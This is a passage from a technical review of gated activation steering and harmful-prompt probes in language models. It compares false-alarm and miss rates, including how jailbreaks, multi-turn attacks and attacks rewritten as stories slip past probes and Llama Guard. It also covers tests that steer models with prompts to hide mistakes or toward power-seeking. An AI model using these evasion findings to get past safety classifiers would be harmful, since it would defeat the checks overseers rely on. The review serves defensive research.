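These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the gate was right. In Hermes 2 Pro, the always-on vector raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 90.8 percentage points and CAST raised it by 1.4, so the gate probably opened on about 1.5% of harmless prompts. The same calculation for harmful prompts gives about 81%. Both estimates assume that the vector works equally well on prompts the gate flagged and prompts it didn't.

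The harmful and harmless test prompts were easy to tell apart. One harmful prompt asks for insults to use against a relative at Easter dinner, while a harmless one asks for three reasons why robots are important in manufacturing. The researchers did not test jailbreaks or borderline prompts, such as harmless questions that contain alarming words. The harmful training prompts were also machine-written variants of Sorry-Bench prompts, so the test prompts had new wording but made the same kinds of requests. CAST's poor results on bias in Siu and colleagues' benchmark suggest it would do worse on prompts that are harder to tell apart.

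The refusal counts are somewhat uncertain because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any of a list of expressions, including "sorry", "illegal" and "consequences". An answer that explained how to commit a crime and added that it was illegal would therefore count as a refusal. This affects all the columns of the table, but not necessarily equally.

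Lee and colleagues didn't report results on a benchmark of general ability either. Because a closed gate leaves the model unchanged, any loss of ability would depend on how often the gate opens on a benchmark's questions. A low false-alarm rate on Alpaca instructions doesn't guarantee a low rate on questions about virology or criminal law.

### False alarms when few requests need steering

Stickland and colleagues tested two other gates, using a vector that makes Llama 2 7B more cautious. One was a logistic probe, which estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as

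p = σ(w·h),

where h is the prompt's hidden state at layer 20, w is a learned vector of weights, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. They trained it on 7,500 prompts, half of them harmful. Half of the prompts, including many harmless ones, were wrapped in jailbreaks, so the probe could not succeed simply by treating every jailbreak as harmful. The other gate was Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters and roughly doubles the memory needed.

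The test for false alarms used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and roleplay. The probe classified 80% of these questions as safe, and Llama Guard 2 classified all of them as safe. On a set of adversarial prompts, the probe flagged 67% and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%. Failing to flag a prompt was not clearly an error in some cases, because the prompt asked for something like fiction about a crime.

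The effect on answer quality closely matches the formula at the start of this section. GPT-4 gave the model's MT-Bench answers an average score of 6.53 without steering and 6.05 with constant steering. If the probe turns steering on for 20% of the questions, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.48, or about 0.10. The measured score was 6.43, a loss of 0.10. With Llama Guard 2, which never turned steering on for these questions, the score stayed at 6.53.

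Gating also reduced the benefit of steering, which was already small. Constant steering at this strength lowered the attack success rate from 20.3% to 19.3%, compared with 19.6% when gated by the probe and 20.0% when gated by Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 2 kept less of the benefit even though it flagged slightly more adversarial prompts. It may have missed more of the prompts on which steering made a difference, but differences this small could also be noise.

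In ordinary use, harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, which makes the false-alarm rate more important than it looks. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests need steering. At the rates above, the probe would have these results:

| | Steered | Not steered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs steering | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Needs no steering | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |

Only 67 of the 2,047 steered requests, or about 3%, would have needed steering. Unlike constant steering, the gate would still leave four-fifths of the harmless requests unsteered. But if the vector made the model refuse every steered request, the probe would cause about 30 false refusals for every harmful request it caught.

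Llama Guard 2 would turn steering on for 70 of the 100 requests that need it and, at its measured false-alarm rate, for no others. However, seeing no false alarms in 80 questions is weak evidence that they are rare, because a true rate of 3.7% would still give a 5% chance of seeing none in 80 independent questions. At that rate, Llama Guard 2 would turn steering on for about 370 harmless requests, five times as many as the harmful ones it caught. The probe's false-alarm rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 30%. The measured rate may be too low, because Stickland and colleagues used the probe's accuracy on the same MT-Bench prompts to choose its layer.

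If a gate catches 67% of the requests that need steering, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.7% for at least half of the requests it steers to need steering. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 440 harmless prompts with no false alarms. The prompts would also have to resemble real traffic, which 80 benchmark questions may not.

CAST has the same problem. Its grid search maximises F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which favours a threshold that allows too many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the refusal rates for Hermes 2 Pro imply 64 more correct refusals and about 139 more false ones. The estimate of 139 is based on a difference of seven prompts out of 500, so it could easily be much higher or lower.

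### Unfamiliar and disguised prompts

A gate's error rates can change sharply when prompts come from a new source. The studies below tested detection without steering, but a gate for steering depends on the same kind of classifier.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the hidden states of seven models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, as in CAST, and the harmful ones came from one of two question sets. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

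To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Classifiers trained on the original prompts flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, most of the false alarms disappeared. The classifiers also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. They had apparently learned to recognise typical phrasing and vocabulary more than harm. CAST's condition vector could have the same weakness because its harmful and harmless examples also came from different sources, though its harmful examples covered a wider range of topics.

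More varied training data helps, but does not solve the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary text. He trained each probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, testing on the left-out dataset lowered the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, from 0.996 to 0.912. The probes caught 91% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 15–42% for the same model in Wang and colleagues' study, but only 43% of HarmBench prompts.

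The false alarm rate also depended heavily on where the prompts came from. The probe flagged 0.4% of prompts in one collection of ordinary instructions and 17% in a collection of business emails. A developer who measured only the first would badly underestimate how often the gate would open in an email assistant. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources did not eliminate this difference.

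Fomin's comparison with Llama Guard also shows why a single detection rate can mislead. Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. The probe, which takes less compute, caught 65% of plainly harmful requests and 60% of jailbreaks, with a similar false-alarm rate of 3.7%. A safety-trained model already refuses most plainly harmful requests, so a gate for a refusal vector is most useful on jailbreaks, where the probe did better.

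A small change to the input can improve such probes. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's prompt with a short instruction to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. They discarded the instruction's effect on the model's memory so that it didn't change the model's answer. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort prompts into meaningless classes A and B worked about as well as naming the classes malicious and benign, although the real names helped more when the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms. The gain was small in Qwen, where the probe was already accurate.

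Better ways of combining information across tokens can matter more. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because attacks are rare, they chose a threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table compares three classifiers: a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens; their chosen probe, which scores short windows of tokens and takes the highest result; and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

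| Prompts | Error | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
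| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Averaging activations fails on long prompts because a short harmful request barely changes the mean over hundreds of thousands of tokens. CAST extracts its condition vector from averages over whole prompts, and Lee and colleagues, who developed CAST, warn that this could introduce biases related to length.

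If 100 of 10,000 requests were short attacks and the rest were ordinary, the window probe would flag 91 of the attacks and about 69 harmless requests. That is far better than the logistic probe in the earlier example. If attackers disguised their requests as stories, the window probe would catch only about 58 of them. False alarms would be more frequent in a product for security professionals, whose ordinary questions resemble attacks.

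Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier, sending inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the confidence intervals overlapped. A steering system could check borderline prompts the same way before applying the vector.

### Closing the gate on unfamiliar prompts

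Another kind of gate closes when a prompt is unlike the examples used to build the steering vector. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, tested one that works with many steering methods. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and measures the distance ρ to its 32nd-nearest neighbour among the examples of unwanted behaviour. It then multiplies the change that steering would make by

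g = 1 / [ 1 + (ρ/ρ₀)²⁰⁰ ],

where ρ₀ is a reference distance that 98% of the examples fall within. The large exponent makes this almost an on-off switch. At the reference distance, g is 0.5, but it rises to 0.88 if the prompt is 1% closer and falls to 0.12 if it is 1% farther away. The gate computes g once and uses it for the whole answer.

The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful answers and then tested it on mathematics and general knowledge. These are the results for the difference-of-means vector:

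| | Truthful and informative answers | Mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Always steered | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| With the gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |

The gate removed the losses in mathematics and general knowledge and kept most of the gain in truthfulness. With three other steering methods, it also brought mathematics scores back to within 1.4 points of the unsteered model's. The gate lowered truthfulness scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points across all four methods.

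The test may have been easier than real use, because the mathematics and general-knowledge prompts had a different format from the truthfulness prompts. A related gate by the same researchers reduced steering to 7% of its normal size on mathematics and to zero on general knowledge, but only to 50% on search-engine questions that shared the truthfulness format. The gate may therefore have been responding partly to the format of the prompt.

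The nearest-neighbour gate was also sensitive to its reference distance. When the researchers raised the share of examples within that distance from 98% to 99.5%, Llama's mathematics score fell from 47.5% to 11.6%. In Mistral 7B, the same change raised the truthfulness score from 42.7% to 59.5% and left mathematics unchanged. A setting that preserves one model's mathematics score can withhold most of the useful steering from another, so a developer has to calibrate the gate on prompts that need steering and prompts that do not.

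This approach suits a vector with a narrow purpose better than one meant to stop attacks, because a new jailbreak may not resemble any of the examples, and the gate would then leave the model unsteered. CAST with a reversed condition steers prompts that don't match the permitted topic, so it is more likely to stop a new attack but also more likely to refuse an unusual harmless request.

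## Does adjusting the strength at every token work better?

A gate that uses only the prompt cannot adjust to the text the model generates afterwards. A harmless-looking prompt can lead to a toxic answer, and even a toxic answer consists largely of ordinary words. Token-level gates set the steering strength at each token based on that token's activation, so the steered positions don't have to be chosen in advance. In most comparisons they do less damage than constant steering, but some gated methods have done worse than steering with no gate.

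### How Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering works

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* introduces a token-level gate, DSAS, that works with many existing steering methods. It needs three sets of examples:

- The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic sentences.
- The target set shows the wanted behaviour, such as non-toxic sentences.
- The control set contains inputs on which the steered model should behave exactly as the unsteered one does.

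The source and target sets determine the steering, while the source and control sets determine the gate. If the wanted behaviour is broad, such as ordinary polite text, one kind of example can serve as both target and control. If it is narrow, such as a few stock refusal phrases, a separate control set has to cover ordinary text, or the model may start refusing harmless requests.

The gate is a logistic probe at each steered layer. In this section, t is the activation at one token and h is the gate's output, a number between 0 and 1:

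h(t) = σ(θ·t + b).

The steered activation is

t′ = (1 − h(t)) t + h(t) T(t),

where T(t) is the activation that the underlying steering method would produce. For ordinary vector addition, T(t) = t + αv, and the formula simplifies to t′ = t + h(t)αv. A token with a gate value of 0.05 gets a twentieth of the usual push, and a token with a value of 0.9 gets nine-tenths of it.

The training data has labels for whole sentences but not for single tokens. Labelling every token of a toxic sentence as toxic would give some tokens the wrong label, so the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained the probe on the averages, with source sentences labelled 1 and control sentences labelled 0. They used only 32 sentences of each kind, and with so few examples and more than a thousand dimensions, a linear probe can separate the two sets even if they differ only by chance. To reduce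 this risk, the researchers first applied principal component analysis (PCA) and kept five components. The probes were about as accurate without PCA, but PCA made training 40 to 57 times faster. After training, the projection can be folded into θ, so the gate adds little more than one dot product per token at each layer. In two Qwen models, generation was 2–6% slower than with plain steering.

DSAS usually works best above the normal full steering strength because its probe learns from averages but acts on single tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, tokens that the probe rated as toxic and non-toxic were 2.84 times as far apart as the averages for toxic and non-toxic sentences. If DSAS moves only the toxic tokens, it has to move each of them further.

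The researchers also checked whether the gate picks out toxic words by running it on 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic comments, it ranked a marked token above an unmarked one 70–76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate therefore concentrates steering on toxic words but also steers many others.

A second version trains the gate and the steering together. It builds on LinEAS, a method that learns to rescale and shift each entry of an activation. At each layer, the training loss is

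loss = D(steered source, target) + γ (1/n) Σ ‖t̂ᵢ − tᵢ‖².

The first term, a Wasserstein distance, measures how far the steered source activations are from the target activations as a group. In the second term, tᵢ is the average activation of control sentence i without steering, and t̂ᵢ is its average with steering. This squared penalty is necessary because the first term does not train the gate to close on ordinary text. Without the penalty, the gate learned values close to 1 everywhere, which is the same as having no gate.

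The penalty's weight, γ, made little difference over a wide range. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity stayed between 12% and 13% for weights from 0.02 to 10. At a weight of 50, general knowledge was exactly as good as without steering, but toxicity rose to 23%, almost the unsteered level.

### The toxicity test

The researchers took their training sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and tested the models on TET, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. A classifier scored the answers for toxicity. The researchers ran each method at many strengths and reported the lowest toxicity it reached. To limit the loss of capability, they counted only strengths that raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3% of its original value.

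The experiments combined DSAS with three steering methods: the difference-of-means vector, LinEAS, and ITI, which pushes activations at right angles to a classifier's boundary. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
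| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| LinEAS and gate trained together | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine combinations of model and steering method, and its curves across different strengths were generally better too. Training the gate and LinEAS together helped in Gemma but not in the two Qwen models. These joint-training figures are for a gate that uses a ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A version with the usual sigmoid did better in Gemma, at 0.9%, and worse in both Qwen models.

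But the budget favours gated methods, because a good gate stays nearly closed on Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions, which are almost all non-toxic. The budget therefore doesn't measure damage to steered answers, and neither does the toxicity score, because nonsense is not toxic. When the researchers added the difference-of-means vector at a different point in Qwen 1.5B, toxicity fell to 0%, but perplexity rose above 100 and MMLU accuracy fell below chance.

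In a demonstration with bananas as the forbidden topic, DSAS's gate kept steering from disrupting an unrelated prompt but did not make the vector less disruptive where it was active. Given the opening of a story about an old man, the model wrote about programming under plain steering, but with DSAS it continued the story normally, even at twice the strength. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, DSAS with the difference-of-means vector made the model write about numbered files.

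### Why a gate can do worse than none

CAST, which checks each prompt once, left 14.1% of Gemma's answers toxic, compared with 4.5% for the ungated vector. It did almost no damage: MMLU accuracy and perplexity barely changed. The problem was that the gate seldom opened. Let r be the share of the original toxicity that comes from prompts the gate catches, and e the share of that toxicity that the vector removes. Then

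toxicity removed = r × e.

Without a gate, steering reaches every prompt. The ungated vector removed 76% of Gemma's toxicity, and CAST, which uses a gate, removed 24%. If the vectors were equally effective on the prompts they reached, CAST's gate caught the prompts responsible for only about a third of the toxicity. Stronger steering can remove more toxicity on the prompts the gate catches, but it doesn't affect the prompts the gate misses. For a given limit on capability loss, a gate therefore helps only if it prevents enough damage that the steering can be made strong enough to compensate for the missed prompts.

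The gate's training score did not reliably predict how well CAST would work. CAST's grid search reached an F1 of 0.73 in Gemma. If half the examples were toxic, a gate that always opened would score 0.67, so 0.73 is a weak result. But the search reached similar scores, 0.73 and 0.70, in the two Qwen models, where CAST did better than the ungated vector. A wider search might have produced a better gate for Gemma, because this one tried only thresholds from 0 to 0.05, and the best threshold for one of Lee and colleagues' models was 0.558. The gate was also not the only difference between the methods, since CAST steered layers 15 to 23, while the other vectors acted on the outputs of the attention step.

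A continuous gate is less likely to fail this way. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the activations used to train DSAS in Qwen 1.5B. As the probe lost the ability to tell toxic from non-toxic text, its output settled around 0.5 for all text, which resulted in ordinary steering at half strength. A developer can correct this by doubling the strength. A binary gate that has learned nothing useful may stay shut on most prompts that need steering.

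Comparisons with CAST also depend on which version the researchers ran. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* keeps the original's single decision for the whole answer, but Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, describe a test on the model's current hidden state. A version that repeats the test at every token could start or stop steering partway through an answer, which the original cannot do.

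### Other ways to set the strength

MERA, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2025, calculates the smallest change that satisfies a classifier. As *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* describes it, the method sets a limit p₀ on the predicted probability of unwanted behaviour. If an activation is within the limit, nothing happens. Otherwise, MERA finds the shortest vector v that brings the probability down to p₀. For a linear classifier σ(w·t + b), the solution is

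v = −[ (w·t + b − L) / ‖w‖² ] w, where L = ln[ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ].

The push is proportional to the activation's distance from the boundary. If w has length 1 and L is 0, an activation 3 units past the boundary moves by 3 units, and one 0.1 units past it moves by 0.1. Steering therefore does little harm when the classifier wrongly flags an activation near the boundary. In the toxicity test, MERA beat ITI, the ungated method it most resembles, in all three models, but ITI with DSAS did better than MERA. MERA has no separate control set, so it may steer ordinary text that falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

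MAT-Steer handles several behaviours at once. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each attribute, such as truthfulness or lack of bias, its own steering vector vₖ and its own gate Gₖ:

t′ = t + Σ Gₖ(t) vₖ, with Gₖ(t) = σ(wₖ·t + bₖ).

Their example is the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?" The word "harmed" takes a contested claim for granted, so the gate for bias should open there and stay nearly closed on words such as "the". Training combines four aims:

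- The steered activations of bad answers should resemble those of good answers. The loss compares the two groups as whole distributions, so the data doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same question.
- The gates should stay near zero on activations from good answers. This penalty is the sum of the squared gate values.
- Few gates should open on any one activation from a bad answer. This penalty is the sum of the gate values themselves, which pushes many of them towards zero.
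- The vectors should be orthogonal, so that steering for one attribute doesn't cancel or amplify steering for another.

After steering, MAT-Steer rescales the activation to its original length. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. MAT-Steer's average rating was higher in 72% of comparisons with ITI and 56% with the strongest rival steering method. These comparisons tested complete methods, so they don't isolate the gates' contribution to the gain. Rating verbosity and complexity may also favour longer answers.

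AlphaSteer, introduced by Sheng and colleagues in 2025, replaces the gate with a matrix. It was designed to make models refuse harmful requests. The steered activation is

t′ = t + αWPt.

The matrix P removes the directions that activations from benign prompts occupy, so Pt is zero for those prompts and they get no push. The researchers then fit W so that WPt is close to a refusal vector when the prompt is harmful. Suppose benign activations usually have the form (x, 0), so P keeps only the second entry. If W turns (0, 2) into the full refusal vector, a harmful activation of (3, 2) gets the full push and a benign one of (5, 0) gets none. But an unusual benign activation of (5, 0.5) would get a quarter of the push. Real activations vary slightly in almost every direction, so the protection is approximate.

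W also has many more parameters than a single probe. In Qwen 2.5 7B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, W has almost 13 million. AlphaSteer did poorly in that model, leaving more toxicity than the plain difference-of-means vector, and *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* attributes this to W's size. The test was hard for AlphaSteer because it supplied only a few dozen training sentences and concerned toxicity instead of refusal.

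Adaptive Angular Steering, by Vu and Nguyen, rotates the activation instead of adding a vector. The rotation takes place in a plane that contains the target feature's direction d, and it leaves the activation's length unchanged. The method rotates an activation only if its dot product with d is positive. This makes sense for suppressing a feature, since an activation that points away from d has little of the feature to suppress. For introducing a behaviour the model doesn't yet show, the same rule could skip the tokens that most need steering. The rule also ignores the size of the dot product, so an activation with a barely positive value gets the same rotation as one with a strongly positive value.

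### Clamping a feature can already be conditional

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The strength of feature i is

aᵢ(t) = ReLU(wᵢ·t + bᵢ),

so the feature is exactly zero on most tokens. Clamping sets its strength to a chosen value c:

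t′ = t + (c − aᵢ(t)) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction the dictionary assigns to the feature. If c is 0, the change is −aᵢ(t)dᵢ. On a token where the feature is inactive, this equals zero and the model runs as usual. The encoder is therefore already a gate, and its quality depends on how well the feature detects the unwanted behaviour. Removing a direction from the activation by projection is similar, because the change shrinks with the activation's component along that direction. But that component is rarely exactly zero, whereas the ReLU produces a true zero.

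Clamping to a positive value, however, changes the activations even when the feature is inactive. If c is 5, the formula then adds 5dᵢ, just as constant steering would. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests this kind of clamping on a refusal feature. In a poster on the same work, O'Brien reports that steering Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal severely damaged factual recall and reasoning, and suggests conditional steering as a possible remedy.

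Conditional clamping sets a feature to a non-zero value only when the feature is already active. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty and Shportko, 2025) used it to suppress dangerous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B. Clamping features linked to questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, made the model worse at the harmful questions while largely preserving its performance on harmless ones.

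In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on a practical programming problem. A company was using language models to write fuzz tests, which feed unusual inputs to software to find bugs, and wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, a notation for matching patterns in text. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried better prompts and a second model to rewrite the answers, and had given up on both. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Python code at layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, then used the features both to detect regular expressions and to steer the model away from them. This worked better than steering with directions from supervised probes and had fewer side effects.

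Part of that advantage may come from the condition rather than the autoencoder. Most code contains no regular expressions, so a method that acts only when one is likely will leave most code unchanged. A probe could apply the same kind of condition to an ordinary steering vector. An experiment has to give both methods equally good conditions to show that the autoencoder's features themselves are better.

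### Long conversations

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests token-level gates over several turns. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to hide their own mistakes or to dismiss a user's distress, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. They trained a logistic classifier on averaged activations from 50 scenarios for each trait. They steered along the direction of its weights and used its decision boundary m to determine which tokens to steer.

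Let ρ be a token's projection onto the steering direction. The researchers compared three rules:

- The fixed-strength rule adds the same vector to every token.
- The fixed-target rule moves every token with ρ < m to a chosen value s and leaves the rest alone.
- The mirror rule changes ρ by 2α(m − ρ) if ρ < m and leaves other tokens alone. At α = 1, it reflects the token to the other side of the boundary. At α = 0.5, it moves the token exactly to the boundary, much as MERA does.

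The table gives results for Llama. A judge model assigned the trait scores, which range from 0 to 100, to single answers under the malicious prompts.

| Rule | Honesty | MMLU when steering for honesty | Compassion | MMLU when steering for compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed strength | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Fixed target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
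| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

When steering for honesty, the fixed-target gate lowered MMLU by about 16 points, compared with 13 points with no gate. In Llama, tokens from neutral text often fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the gate opened on many tokens that needed no correction and moved each of them all the way to the target. Suppose the boundary is 0 and the target is 5. Both rules would misclassify a neutral token at −0.1, but the fixed-target rule would move it by 5.1, while the mirror rule with α = 4, the value used for honesty, would move it by only 0.8, so the same error does much less harm.

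Some of the mirror rule's advantage may come from weaker steering, because the researchers did not compare the methods at equal effect on the target trait. They chose the settings with the highest trait scores that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. In Qwen, constant steering raised honesty to 80, compared with 66 for the fixed target and 54 for the mirror rule, but both gated rules scored higher than constant steering on compassion.

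In the long conversations, a second, unsteered copy of the model played the user. Twenty conversations ran for five turns and were about concealed failures, and 40 ran for ten turns with a distressed user. All three rules restored the target trait and maintained it across turns. They differed mainly in repetition, which the researchers measured as the share of sentences and four-word sequences that resembled or matched earlier turns. The model repeated itself most under constant steering and least under the mirror rule. In the conversations about concealed failures, it repeated itself about as much under the mirror rule as an unsteered model did with an honest prompt.

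With constant steering for compassion, answers also became less coherent over the ten turns of conversation, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18%. That share stayed stable under the mirror rule. The difference may arise because each steered answer becomes part of the next prompt, so a constant push acts on text it has already distorted, while a gate can leave text alone once it is on the right side of the boundary.

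All of these conversations had a malicious prompt and so needed steering. The tests of general ability used separate, much shorter exchanges. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a gate would keep steering off throughout a long, harmless conversation, as it would need to in a system where steering is always available.

### Gated methods in a rival's comparison

Luo and colleagues tested three adaptive methods as baselines for their own, SKOP, which changes the steering vector instead of gating it. In the attention step, each token has a query, and the model compares it with the key of each earlier token to decide how much to draw on that token. Adding αr to a query changes its score for token j by

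α(r·kⱼ) / √d,

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in a key. If the scores of all tokens shift equally, attention stays the same. If they shift unequally, the model may look away from information it needs. For example, when Luo and colleagues steered a model towards power-seeking, it claimed that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the question. SKOP removes the parts of r that most strongly shift attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, in the 20% of attention heads most prone to this.

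The adaptive baselines were CAST, adaptive Angular Steering and SADI, which amplifies selected activations in proportion to their size. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour rating is the average of scores from 1 to 4 for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. General ability is the average accuracy on instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Behaviour rating | Truthfulness | General ability |
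|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Difference of means | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| CAST | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| Adaptive Angular Steering | 2.12 | 56.9 | 49.7 |
| SADI | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

CAST kept about 40% of the difference-of-means vector's gain in the behaviour rating and 53% of its loss in general ability. A gate that opened at random on 40% of inputs should keep 40% of both, so this version of CAST was not usefully selective. In Gemma, it kept 27% of the gain and 55% of the loss. SADI did better. In Llama, its behaviour rating almost equalled that of ITI, which acts on the same part of the model without a gate, but it scored 45.4 on general ability, compared with ITI's 26.4.

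The comparison puts all the baselines at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise the target behaviour, without limiting the damage to general ability, which they then measured at that strength. They also steered every layer, whereas Lee and colleagues had selected particular layers for CAST. A developer who limited the loss of general ability would choose weaker settings, which might change the ranking. The mathematics scores come from only 100 questions.

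Another test by Luo and colleagues supports correcting the vector itself. They shortened the vectors in the high-risk heads to their lengths under SKOP but left their directions unchanged. Truthfulness was almost the same as with SKOP (64.5 compared with 64.1), but average accuracy on common sense and mathematics was 36.4, compared with 62.6 under SKOP. Changing the vector's direction in a fifth of the heads prevented most of the damage, at the same steering strength and with no gate.

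## Does steering fewer token positions do less damage?

A gate that checks every token needs training data and can misclassify unfamiliar text. A simpler way to limit damage is to steer fewer positions, chosen in advance or at random, regardless of content. In most comparisons, this preserves more fluency and accuracy than steering every token. How much of the target behaviour remains depends on whether the model commits to the behaviour early in its answer or has to maintain it throughout.

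### How much strength each position can take

Researchers usually steer every token of the prompt, only its last token, every token of the output, or the prompt and output together. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the strength at which each choice makes most outputs nonsensical or heavily repetitive. They used difference-of-means vectors and outputs of at most 32 tokens.

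| Steered positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

The last prompt token could be steered at 10 to 16 times the strength that the whole prompt could. The number of steered positions doesn't explain the whole pattern. Steering every token of a 20-token prompt at strength 5 adds up to 100, while steering 32 output tokens at strength 50 adds up to 1,600, yet Gemma broke down at about the same point. One likely reason is that steering the whole prompt distorts everything the model has stored about the request, while steering the output leaves that information intact.

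These limits concern only coherence, so they don't show which steering position gives the largest target effect before the text breaks down. The limit for output tokens might also be lower in long answers, where the effect of steering can build up over more tokens.

### Why a brief push can last

When a model writes its 200th token, it doesn't recompute the previous 199. It keeps a key and a value for each of them, at every layer, in a store called the key-value cache. An attention head compares the current token's query q with each stored key k_j and outputs a weighted average of the values v_j:

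o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, with a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a key. Steering a hidden state changes the keys and values that the layers above compute from it, and these stay in the cache after steering stops. The text carries the effect forward too, since an answer that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing.

A prompt also works through stored keys and values. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that, for a single attention head, steering an existing token can exactly match the effect of adding an instruction token. Suppose the head gives the last prompt token a weight of 1 and would give an added instruction token a weight of 3. Steering can produce the same head output without the added token by changing the last prompt token's weight to 4 and its value to one quarter of its original value plus three quarters of the instruction token's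 value. Such a shift exists if some direction in the hidden state changes the token's weight without changing its value.

With all other hidden states fixed, the match is exact for one query and for others that differ from it only in certain directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch grew as queries moved away from this set, and it tended to be larger with more steered tokens or a longer instruction. The result is a reason to expect brief steering to work somewhat like a prompt, but it doesn't prove that the two will have the same effect in a whole model.

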